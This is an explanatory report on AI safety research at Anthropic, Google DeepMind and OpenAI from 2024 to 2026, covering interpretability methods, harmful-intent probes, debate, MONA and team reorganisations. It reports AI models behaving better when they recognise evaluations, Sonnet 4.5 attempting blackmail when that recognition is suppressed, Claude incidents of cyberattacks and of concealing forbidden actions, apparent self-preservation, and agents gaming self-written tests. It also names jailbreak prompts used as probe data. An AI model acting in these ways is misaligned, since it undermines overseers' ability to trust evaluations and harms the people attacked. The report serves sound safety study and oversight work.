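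Amodei wants something like a brain scan for models that would probably reveal a tendency to lie, a desire for power, or a weakness to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI to diagnose a patient and then check the treatment. He expected such scans to become a key part of testing the most capable models.

Amodei said he would "bet strongly" on achieving the scan within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic therefore set a more modest goal, that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

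He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability too. As a further reason, he said Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from it, especially in industries that pay for explanations. He also asked governments to make companies disclose their safety practices and to restrict chip exports to China. He hoped that a lead of one or two years would let US companies use part of it to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. A US company benefits from limits on its Chinese competitors however it uses the lead, so this part of his advice deserves more caution.

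### The objection that models are too complex

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), published the following month, recommended nearly the opposite. It advised companies to scale down mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model from its parts, and to plan as if it will fail.

The theoretical argument is that a leading model may be too complex for a short explanation to capture. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists do not explain a decision by adding up neurons. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If an explanation that short captured everything that mattered, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that worked just as well. An explanation that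 omitted rare cases would miss the ones where accidents tend to happen.

The article also reviews how earlier methods turned out:

| Method | What it seemed to offer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation, from 2015 | Images showing what a single unit responds to, such as whiskers | Many units respond to unrelated things, and typical images are hard to read |
| Saliency maps | The parts of an image that decided the model's answer | The maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the model |
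| Top examples for units in BERT, an early language model | A clear pattern in the sentences that activate a unit | The pattern vanished with a different set of sentences |
| Circuit analysis of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla | A group of components responsible for one task | It took months, and performance fell when the task's format changed slightly |
| Sparse autoencoders | A short list of meaningful features | They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent |

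The proposed alternative is representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many units and changes them directly, for instance to make a model more honest. The critic has worked on this method and so has a stake in the comparison, as Amodei does in his.

The complexity argument is convincing against trying to explain everything a model does, but less so against trying to answer narrower questions. Whether a model currently represents its situation as a test is a yes-or-no question, and an auditor can use the answer without understanding how the model writes poetry. Much of Amodei's scan would consist of such questions. The argument about rare cases is harder to answer, because a detector that works in ordinary situations may still miss the one in which the model does serious damage.

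The article's record of failed methods was also fair in May 2025, and Astral Codex Ten's account of the period agrees with much of it. Different teams that mapped the same model found different features, and features that had seemed clearly defined turned out to be vague. Lie detectors built from such maps generally did no better than simpler methods. The best reply to the article is the work Anthropic's team did the following year, when its methods no longer involved trying to list every feature.

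### Turning activations into sentences

One of these methods helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it in words. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recover the activation:

activation → description in words → reconstructed activation

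The verbalizer and reconstructor are trained together to make the reconstruction match the original. The reconstructor can't recover important information that the description leaves out, so the verbalizer learns to include it.

This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so two copies of a model could in principle develop a private code in which odd word choices carry information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other interpretability tools and by varying the prompts. They also found that the descriptions became more informative during training on three models of different sizes and ages.

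In one test scenario, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was about to shut it down was having an affair. It declined to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons. It never suggested in its written reasoning that the situation might be a test, but the descriptions of its activations included phrases such as "this feels like a constructed scenario". The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions showed the model recognising a test more than 5% of the time. In most of the 16, it almost never wrote this down.

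The researchers also ran a more controlled version of the auditing game, in which AI agents did the investigating. Agents that could read the descriptions were better at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than agents that couldn't. Some succeeded without seeing the data that had made the model misbehave. Unlike the original game, this comparison measures what the tool adds, though the flaw was still planted.

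### Words the model does not write

In July 2026 the team published a second method, the Jacobian lens, along with a larger claim about how Claude works. *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small collection of internal patterns, which Anthropic named the J-space. Each pattern is linked to a word, and the model can hold the pattern without writing the word. The paper compares these patterns to thoughts that people are conscious of and can report, as opposed to unconscious processing such as posture control.

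A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it gives, for each number in a layer's activations, how much a small change would alter the model's later computation. The researchers calculate this at many positions in many texts and take the average, which leaves them with one fixed table per layer. To take a reading, they multiply:

reading = average Jacobian × activation

Suppose a layer had only two numbers. Typically, raising the first by 1 would raise the score for "spider" by 2, and raising the second by 1 would lower it by 1. An activation of (3, 1) would then give "spider" a reading of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Loosely speaking, words with high readings are the ones the model is ready to use.

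Swapping the patterns shows that they affect the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" in a question about how many legs a spider has, the answer changed from 8 to 6. A single swap from France to China changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* also reports that when the researchers suppressed the J-space altogether, Claude still wrote fluently and answered simple factual questions, but could no longer summarise, write rhymes or reason in several steps. Given a passage in Spanish, it continued in good Spanish while calling the language French.

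The researchers then repeated the blackmail test on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space while the model was still reading the emails. When the researchers disabled those patterns, the model attempted blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test, so its score had made it look safer than it was.

That result is useful to evaluators, who otherwise have no good way to correct for a model that recognizes their tests. But it comes from Anthropic's study of its own model, and researchers are still changing the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text add so much noise that they corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts activations into groups, calculates a separate Jacobian for each, and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. They have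 published their code, so outsiders can try it on open models. The work came out of a project in Anthropic's Fellows Program, so a count of the permanent team might not include everyone who worked on it.

By late 2026, the returns from interpretability were no longer "roughly nonexistent", as the AI Frontiers article had described them. The article was more accurate about the direction of research. Both new methods are close to what the critic had recommended, because they read broad patterns across many units rather than taking a model apart into its smallest pieces.

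In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the startup Goodfire, disputed the other half of the article, claiming that a model's individual units are readable after all. He estimated from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model, that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" (apparently the positive and negative sides of each unit, counted separately) have one main function. He also argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition, the idea behind the early agenda of Anthropic's team.

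Some OpenAI staff greeted this as a historic discovery, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, were much less enthusiastic. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers it an important advance but warns against comparing the 90% with an earlier figure of 1.7%, since the two measure different things. If Cammarata is right, autoencoders with millions of features may have been unnecessary.

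### Where the 2027 target stands

On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a change of course by Anthropic's interpretability team. If "by 2027" means before the year begins rather than before it ends, Anthropic had four weeks left. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into parts, but over the past year its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

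One reason was that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to models' internal reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read activations may have to detect what the written reasoning leaves out.

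The other reason was the company's own incidents, in which Claude had carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and had tried to conceal actions it was not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to understand the model's internal reasoning at the time, and the interpretability team has put a lot of effort into these investigations, so some of its members now do work that would count as evaluations or monitoring at another company. Even an exact headcount of the team for late 2026 would overstate how many people were studying how models work in general.

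The new priorities suit the 2027 target better than the old ones did. Detecting most problems does not require a complete account of a model, and results like those for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 are the kind of detection Amodei had in mind. But they are individual cases, and nobody has a complete list of a model's problems, so nobody can tell whether most have been detected. A fair test would be to plant a hundred different flaws, then count how many an auditor found and how often the auditor reported a flaw that wasn't there. Anthropic's benchmark with AI agents is a step toward such a test.

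Full understanding looks further off. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, written in October 2026 in response to Cammarata's announcement, is hopeful about his work but says mechanistic interpretability is "very far from being solved". On present evidence, Anthropic will miss its target under the strict reading. The looser reading gives it until the end of 2027, but without an agreed measure, the company could declare success on fairly thin evidence.

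### The rest of Anthropic's safety work

Most of what makes Claude behave well comes from training, although interpretability gets a lot of attention, partly because Anthropic's chief executive writes essays about it. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, joined Anthropic in May 2024 to lead alignment research in what became its Alignment Science group. *Alignment*, the team's page, divides its work into alignment training, and evaluation and oversight. Alignment training covers the methods, practice environments and data that the company uses to make Claude helpful, harmless and honest. Evaluation and oversight covers tests of the model's behaviour and the safeguards around it, and overlaps with the work of the Frontier Red Team and with automated testing tools such as Petri.

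The same team develops Claude's persona, the character users meet in conversation. Anthropic introduced character training with Claude 3 in 2024, using a variant of Constitutional AI. Researchers choose a trait, such as curiosity, and have the model write messages a user might send in situations where the trait matters. The model answers each message in several ways and ranks the answers by how well they fit the trait. As in the original Constitutional AI method, these rankings replace human ratings, though people still choose the traits and check the results.

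In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier list of principles with a much longer constitution that gives reasons for the behaviour the company wants. Claude uses the document to write and rank training examples, so a few people editing the text can affect every later model. Headcount is therefore a particularly poor measure of how much this work matters.

Anthropic does not say how large the Alignment team or the group that works on character is. The interpretability team depends on both. In 2024 it worked closely with the Alignment team, and Anthropic called the borders between its teams "porous". Lindsey now wants to use interpretability to predict how changes in training will affect a model's alignment, which would make the interpretability and Alignment teams even harder to count separately.

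In late 2026 Anthropic's website listed 50 posts by the Alignment team, 38 by the Frontier Red Team, 35 by the interpretability team and 30 by the Societal Impacts team, which studies how AI affects people. Interpretability accounts for 23% of these 153 posts. The comparison is rough because posts range from major papers to brief updates, and people who train Claude's character, whose work goes straight into the product, have less need to write them.

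## Google DeepMind's move away from sparse autoencoders, 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers stopped trying to explain whole models about a year before Anthropic's team did, and they published the experiment that helped change their minds. In August 2024 they were still working mainly on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They belonged to the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), which had made three big bets over the previous year and a half. Its amplified oversight researchers looked for ways to train models well on tasks that people struggle to judge, its Frontier Safety researchers tested whether models could cause a catastrophe, and its interpretability team hoped to help with both.

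ASAT had nearly doubled since the start of 2023, from somewhere between 16 and 26 people to between 30 and 50.

Even the figure of 50 left out staff who worked on the safety of existing products or on defending models against attacks. A neighbouring group, Gemini Safety, trained the current Gemini models to behave safely, and another, Voices of All in Alignment, worked on models for people with differing values. Anca Dragan led the organisation that contained ASAT and both of these groups. A count of ASAT alone therefore misses much of the company's work on training methods.

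### A year of better autoencoders

In April 2024 Google DeepMind gave the interpretability team's two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic research on them. By August the team had published two new designs, the Gated SAE and the JumpReLU SAE. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and switches the feature off whenever its strength falls below that threshold. Training minimises

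(error in reconstructing the activations)² + λ · (number of active features)

A JumpReLU SAE, like OpenAI's design from the same summer, avoids weakening the features that should be on. OpenAI's design kept a fixed number of features on, but a JumpReLU SAE can use more when a passage requires it.

Both designs gave more accurate reconstructions for a given number of active features. In the team's blind comparisons, judges found the new features no harder to interpret. The team then released Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for every layer of two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, for outside researchers to use.

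The team later regretted much of this year's work. In their December 2025 statement, Nanda and colleagues wrote that they had made significant tactical errors and could have progressed much faster. They had judged SAEs by the trade-off between reconstruction accuracy and the number of active features. Perfect reconstruction would have been very useful but was never likely, and nobody knew how much a slightly smaller error helped.

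The JumpReLU penalty depends only on how often features are active on average, a flaw that this kind of score can't detect. Four features each active on 5% of tokens receive the same penalty as one active on 17% and three active on 1% each. The team found that its SAEs contained features that were active on a large share of tokens, and people often couldn't make sense of them.

### Detecting harmful intent

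The team wanted to test SAEs on a task that mattered to people who didn't care about interpretability. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who published the results in March 2025, reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious tasks, they should already make possible something that was hard to do without them. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt.

This is harder than spotting dangerous words, because a jailbreak can disguise a harmful request. The correct label is still "harmful" even if the jailbreak works. The researchers also included prompts that look harmful but aren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They kept some prompts of both types out of the training data to test whether a detector would work on tricks it hadn't been trained on.

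| | Training | Test on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only sound toxic, and internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Three role-play prompts and a string of characters that confuses the model | Two other jailbreak prompts, known as "evil confidant" and "Pliny" |
| Harmless disguises | Count the words in the request; ignore one item in a list of instructions | Repeat the request in capitals; list synonyms for its key words |
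| Number of prompts | 4,046, plus 1,014 for validation | 3,850 |

The researchers compared two kinds of probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. A dense linear probe gives a weight to every one of the thousands of numbers in an activation. A sparse probe first runs the activation through an SAE and then gives weights to only a few of its features:

sparse score = v₁f₁ + … + vₖfₖ + c, with k between 1 and 50

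One way they chose the k features was to take those whose average strength differed most between harmful and harmless training prompts.

The DeepMind researchers expected a sparse probe to do better than a dense one on unfamiliar prompts. A probe can learn three kinds of pattern from its training data: accidents of the particular examples, clues that work only for that kind of data, and real signs of harmful intent. With enough data, a probe can easily avoid fitting the accidents. The misleading clues are harder to avoid, and a dense probe has thousands of weights that can fit them. If harmful intent were a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, and the SAE had a feature for each, a sparse probe could use those features and would have few weights left to fit anything else.

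The results were the opposite. The numbers below are AUROC values, which give the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Probe | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Dense linear probe | 1.0 | About 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit even the training data | Worse than the dense probe |
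| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the dense probe |
| Dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction | About 0.002 lower than on the original activations | 0.048 lower |

On unfamiliar prompts, the dense probe misordered roughly one pair in a thousand, while a probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction misordered about 49. The SAE had evidently discarded some of the information the probe needed, though the loss hardly showed on familiar prompts.

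The researchers suspected that the Gemma Scope SAEs had missed features specific to conversations because they had not been trained on the model's own replies. Training them further on chats closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and training new SAEs from scratch on chats did no better.

The SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which led the researchers to notice that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. A probe could have scored well just by detecting punctuation. The researchers removed this clue and several others, which presumably helped the dense probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

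It is unclear why the sparse probes failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. The SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. They may also have represented the misleading clues as neatly as the real signs, in which case making a probe sparse would not steer it toward the real ones. The researchers guessed that several of these problems occurred at once, and better SAEs would fix only some of them.

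The team called the results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It also considered that other groups had failed to beat simpler methods when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. Most of the SAE successes it knew of came from rather contrived tasks.

### A hundred and thirteen more tasks

One experiment on one kind of prompt could easily be a fluke. The month before, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had published a much broader comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, covering 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page or whether a tweet was happy. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core results on one of Meta's Llama models.

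They wanted to know what a researcher would gain from having SAE probes available. For each task, they trained five standard kinds of classifier, chose the best one using validation data, and measured its score on separate test data. Then they repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates. If SAE probes are useful, the second score should be higher.

With plenty of clean data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score went down slightly. Some SAE probes looked best on the validation data and then did worse than the classifier they had displaced. Nobody had expected much in these easy conditions, so the researchers made the tasks harder:

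| Difficulty | What the researchers changed | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | As few as two training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced data | As few as 5% of examples, or as many as 95%, had the answer "yes" | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No improvement over an ordinary linear probe |
| Changed prompts | Eight tasks with translated or otherwise altered text | Often worse than an ordinary linear probe |

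One SAE feature detected mentions of a living room almost perfectly in English sentences, with a score of 0.99. When the prompts were changed to French, its score fell to 0.64, because the feature mostly represented the English phrase rather than the concept of a living room.

The comparison also shows that a promising result can easily come from a weak baseline. Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting misuse of biology. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same method, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine information from the whole prompt.

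Kantamneni and colleagues did not conclude that SAEs are worthless. Probing is only one use for them, and even features that exactly matched a model's own concepts might give a classifier only a small advantage. The study is also not fully independent of Google DeepMind. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both this study and Google DeepMind's own, and two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did most of the work under Nanda's supervision in MATS, a mentoring programme. Engels, one of the two, later co-wrote Google DeepMind's paper on production probes. A count of Google DeepMind's staff in early 2025 would not have included these two researchers, although their results influenced its priorities.

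### Did the test measure what SAEs promise?

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. Nanda had described three hopes for SAEs: finding things in a model that nobody had thought to look for, representing each concept crisply, and breaking activations down completely. Nanda believed the harmful-intent experiment had tested the last two, but Marks replied that it had tested neither. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly and completely into concepts people understand, a sparse probe on its features might still generalise no better than a dense one.

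He thought the experiment had actually tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that there had never been a strong reason to believe they do. A fair test would let a person read what the features mean and throw out the irrelevant ones.

Marks gave his own example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and may rely on their gender. Researchers who can see its features could remove the ones for gender, even without data that separates gender from profession. Marks admitted that deleting gendered words had since turned out to work well too, which made the task a less impressive demonstration. He still expected harder cases in which few other methods could work.

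Nanda answered that the experiment was only one of his reasons. Several other practical tests had failed, SAEs had many known faults, such as missing features, and the few successes felt niche. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, finding a use for them should not have been so hard. He also defended the choice of task, saying that safety researchers need to detect harmful intent. He would have been content if SAEs had come close to the dense probe, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. He acknowledged that his team disagreed about how much weight to put on the result.

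Marks has the stronger argument about the sparse probes, since the researchers had written that they were no longer sure even an ideal SAE should do better in that comparison. But his objection does not apply to the probe they trained on the SAE's reconstruction. That probe lost some performance, which it would not have done if the SAE had broken the activations down completely. This is direct evidence that the SAEs they tested were incomplete.

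Marks also argued that when a simple method beats SAEs, researchers should often lose some confidence in interpretability as a whole, since the simple method involves no understanding of the model. Arthur Conmy, who had worked on the experiment, largely agreed. He wrote that he now expected less of interpretability in general and had spent most of his time since the first experiments on model internals and evaluations. His case shows that such a result can change a researcher's work without moving them to another team.

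### What the team stopped doing, and what it kept

The March 2025 decision applied to fundamental research on SAEs, such as designing new kinds and improving their accuracy. Smith and colleagues said they were making this work a lower priority "for the moment" but would keep using SAEs as a tool. They said they might return to it if someone fixed the main faults. They planned to study how training changes a model, examine models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

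The team was also starting an applied interpretability group to make Google's products safer using the models' internals. In an undated hiring notice that mentions the recent move away from SAEs, Google DeepMind said the group would at first consist of Conmy and one new hire. Conmy would run it day to day, and both would report to Nanda. The new hire could expect to spend about half their time on original research and half on applying known methods.

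Two people could hope to make progress because Conmy had already done the tedious engineering work. In an earlier project with Gemini Safety, he had helped build safeguards that read a model's activations while customers used it. The software that runs Gemini is highly optimised, so getting access to its activations meant solving a series of awkward problems. Later projects could reuse the solutions.

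After dense probes outperformed the SAEs in its experiment, the group helped Frontier Safety build probes for cyberattack requests. Google then put these probes into production. Shah and Farquhar call this a complex change that affected many parts of Google's systems, and they say the work started early enough because of the company's frontier safety policy.

It is debatable whether this counts as interpretability, because a probe can flag a problem without showing what the model is thinking. Google DeepMind anticipated this objection in the hiring notice and said it did not want a definition to limit the group's work. That is reasonable for a team that wants results, but it makes "interpretability staff" a looser category there than it was in 2024.

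By July 2025 Nanda no longer expected anyone to reverse-engineer a model fully. He had once seen interpretability as having a small chance of enormous success, but now thought of it as a moderately important tool that would probably work. In December 2025 he and his colleagues turned this view into general advice. They recommended starting with a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, then choosing a measurable task on today's models to stand in for it. They also advised trying the simplest methods first and inventing new ones only when those fail. The team still welcomed curiosity-driven work, but aimed to stop after two weeks and look for a task that could confirm its findings.

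Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same time, drew on an example from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic fixed this with a steering vector, the difference between a model's activations on two contrasting prompts:

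steering vector = activation on a prompt that looks like a test − activation on one that doesn't

new activation = old activation − strength × steering vector

For example, if each activation had only two numbers and the prompts gave (4, 1) and (1, 1), the vector would be their difference, (3, 0). If the model's activation during an evaluation were (5, 2), subtracting the vector once would leave (2, 2), with less of whatever signals a test. When a vector made this way was subtracted from Sonnet 4.5's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Making the vector took only one pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.

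The example supports the team's preference for simple methods, though the 8% figure needs careful interpretation because altering a model's activations can change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to tests. Nanda and colleagues call this a main difficulty of such work.

A more basic objection appeared in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One reader argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's discoveries, so a field that demands a practical purpose within ten years will miss its most important ones. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from modest steps. The objection would be serious if every interpretability researcher gave up on full reverse-engineering, but Nanda and colleagues called it "one bet among several" and argued only that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good elsewhere. Anthropic's team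 was still pursuing full reverse-engineering at the time.

Google DeepMind continued to release SAEs. The team's later Gemma Scope 2, for the newer Gemma 3 models, included SAEs and added skip-transcoders. A transcoder uses sparse features like an SAE, but it learns to predict the output of one part of a model from that part's input, while an SAE reconstructs a single activation. Outside researchers who still believe in these methods can therefore keep testing them without paying to train their own.

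By July 2026, ASAT was calling this area Language Model Interpretability. Nanda still led it, and most of its effort had gone to subjects other than SAEs. One was model forensics, which means investigating whether bad intent was behind a model's suspicious act. In one case, the researchers traced a model's apparent self-preservation to ambiguous instructions. The team also tried out AI agents that compare two versions of a model and report how a training change altered its behaviour. Safety researchers who work on training already use these agents.

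None of these accounts gives the number of people who changed projects. Eight people signed the March 2025 post, including Rohin Shah, who leads all of ASAT. At least three of the others later worked on the production probes.

### Debate and MONA

ASAT's work on amplified oversight changed less, although its early experiments were also disappointing. In 2024 its researchers had two language models debate a question in front of a weaker model that acted as judge. When the debaters had information that the judge lacked, the debate should in theory have been almost as good as giving the judge the information directly, but it was considerably worse. When everyone had the same information, judges who heard a debate did no better than judges who answered alone. The researchers also found only limited evidence that stronger debaters made judges much more accurate, which would have to be true for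 debate to work for very capable models.

The researchers thought the arguments were quite good but the judges were poor, which was somewhat encouraging because judges can be trained. They planned to train the judges to behave more like people and then train the debaters.

A harder problem is the obfuscated argument, in which a dishonest debater can break an easy question into many difficult pieces and hide one false step among them. If there are 100 pieces, the honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to say which piece is false, and a random guess finds it only 1% of the time.

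ASAT's prover-estimator debate changes the opponent's task. The opponent gives a probability for each piece instead of choosing one to attack. If it gives every piece 99%, and the pieces are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and the conclusion no longer looks safe. To rescue it, the dishonest debater has to say which probability is unreasonable. But it made the pieces hard to judge in the first place, so it can't easily do that. Shah and Farquhar describe the method as progress on the problem and do not claim to have solved it.

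The researchers also studied how AI can help human judges check facts. Evidence found by an AI system helped people a lot. When the system also gave its reasoning and its confidence, people could come to trust it too much, and their overall accuracy fell. This matters for any plan that relies on people making the final decision, because extra help can make their judgments less accurate.

A different method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), reduces the need for the judge to catch every trick. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow from it, even many steps later. MONA uses only the immediate reward, plus approval from an overseer for actions that seem likely to help later.

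A coding agent might first write tests and then write a program that must pass them. Under ordinary training, easy tests lead to a higher reward in the second step, so the agent learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, the reward for the program doesn't affect how the agent learns to write tests. Even if the overseer can't tell easy tests from thorough ones, it approves of both equally, so training doesn't favor the easy ones. However, the agent can learn a long plan only if the overseer can see why the plan is good.

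By July 2026 the amplified oversight team was putting most of its effort into debate experiments that it had not yet published. Anyone who estimated ASAT's priorities from its papers would therefore underestimate the weight it gave to oversight relative to interpretability.

### Working on Gemini itself

For years ASAT had mostly avoided work on Gemini's immediate needs. In 2024 it argued that working only on present-day safety practice would slow its research roughly tenfold, because most of that work had little to do with the problems of much more capable AI. It also expected current models to be poor proxies for future ones.

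Google DeepMind has since changed its mind about part of this. In a new area called Deep Alignment, it picks projects that should carry over to future models and works with the Gemini teams to put them into production. Shah and Farquhar give three reasons. First, today's models may be similar enough to the ones that will greatly speed up AI research that progress on today's models will help with those too. Second, choices made now may shape how later models turn out. Third, if AI soon starts to drive its own development, the models that do so will be closely related to the current Gemini, so those are the ones to align.

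Deep Alignment's first publications study the training that follows a model's initial training on text. One examines how each stage of this later training affects Gemini's safety, and attributes much of the result to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Another investigates why simply filtering unsafe examples out of the fine-tuning data often fails. A third explores whether training on specially written documents can give a model good principles. This is work on training methods, and in 2024 most people would have expected it to come from Gemini Safety. ASAT and Gemini Safety were never clearly separated, so a new count of ASAT's staff would be hard to compare with the one from August 2024.

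Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, concede that the team's focus on future AI had probably made it late to some useful work on current models. They were recruiting for every area, and they expected ASAT to spend a growing share of its effort putting its research into practice, much of it in Deep Alignment and control. Control means monitoring and restricting AI agents so that even a misaligned one can do little harm. Frontier Safety, by then the work of many teams across Google, had already made a similar move from research into operations.

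They do not plan to drop the longer-term research to do this. Work on amplified oversight will continue because control may stop working once models become powerful enough, and alignment is the only approach Farquhar and Shah know of that might scale to such models.

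## OpenAI after the Superalignment team, June 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind kept one main safety group and changed what its members worked on, whereas OpenAI repeatedly reorganized its safety groups. In 2023, OpenAI stopped looking for a new head of trust and safety and replaced that division with three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). The teams were Superalignment, Preparedness and Safety Systems, the last of which worked on releasing models safely. By June 2024, Superalignment no longer existed.

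Over the next two years OpenAI closed two smaller teams, had three successive heads of Preparedness and put all its safety teams under a research executive. Its published safety work changed direction much less often. Most of it involves training models to reason from written rules, then reading their reasoning to check whether the training worked.

### Two teams that closed

The AGI Readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned from OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in 2026 that the team studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. The team worried especially about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Its economic research group had already split off and moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other members went to various teams, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer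 just left OpenAI*.

The team mostly did policy research, so closing it had little direct effect on how OpenAI divided people among training methods, evaluations and interpretability. It did remove a group whose job was to ask whether the company was ready for what it was building. Brundage's view was that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for it.

OpenAI set up the Mission Alignment team in September 2024, four months after Superalignment ended, and disbanded it in early 2026, moving its seven employees to other teams. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its purpose as promoting the company's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes a more technical description from OpenAI, about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The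 team's name makes it easy to misread, and Gizmodo took it for a successor to Superalignment.

Platformer's description fits later events better, since the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" rather than taking over a research group. The team's seven members also could not have replaced the roughly 25 people left on Superalignment in May 2024. Some of the seven may have done technical work, but there is no good reason to count the closure of their team as a loss of seven alignment researchers.

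### Who ran Preparedness

Preparedness was a technical team, and its leadership changed more often than its duties did.

| Period | Who was in charge | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT | OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning |
| July 2024 to about March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, with Tejal Patwardhan running daily operations | Candela became an intern on a healthcare team at OpenAI |
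| From about March 2025 | Several teams shared the work | OpenAI put governance under its Safety Advisory Group |
| From February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic | The dispute of August 2026 over whether the team still existed |

OpenAI did not publicly announce either of the first two departures. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, reported the second in April 2025, after Candela mentioned his new job on LinkedIn. A spokesperson then said that different teams now handled capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the Safety Advisory Group, decided which safeguards were necessary.

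Sixteen months later, the Financial Times described a similar arrangement as the end of Preparedness. In between, OpenAI hired Scandinaro as head of preparedness, and Zico Kolter mentioned a preparedness team in court. The team's name evidently disappeared and came back, while much of the work continued under other names.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was glad to see the company update its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but criticised it for quietly dropping its promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned for dangerous tasks. These tests need experienced staff because someone must first train the dangerous version.

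A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that it was never clear what the company had promised or "who was working on it".

### Kolter's two hundred

Kolter's testimony of May 2026 is the best public figure for OpenAI's safety staff. He gave a total of about 200 but no numbers for the individual groups. His descriptions from the witness stand do make it possible to guess which kind of work each group mainly did:

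| Group | Its job, according to Kolter | Closest kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety systems | Guardrails and evaluations | Evaluations and monitoring |
| Preparedness | The Preparedness Framework | Evaluations |
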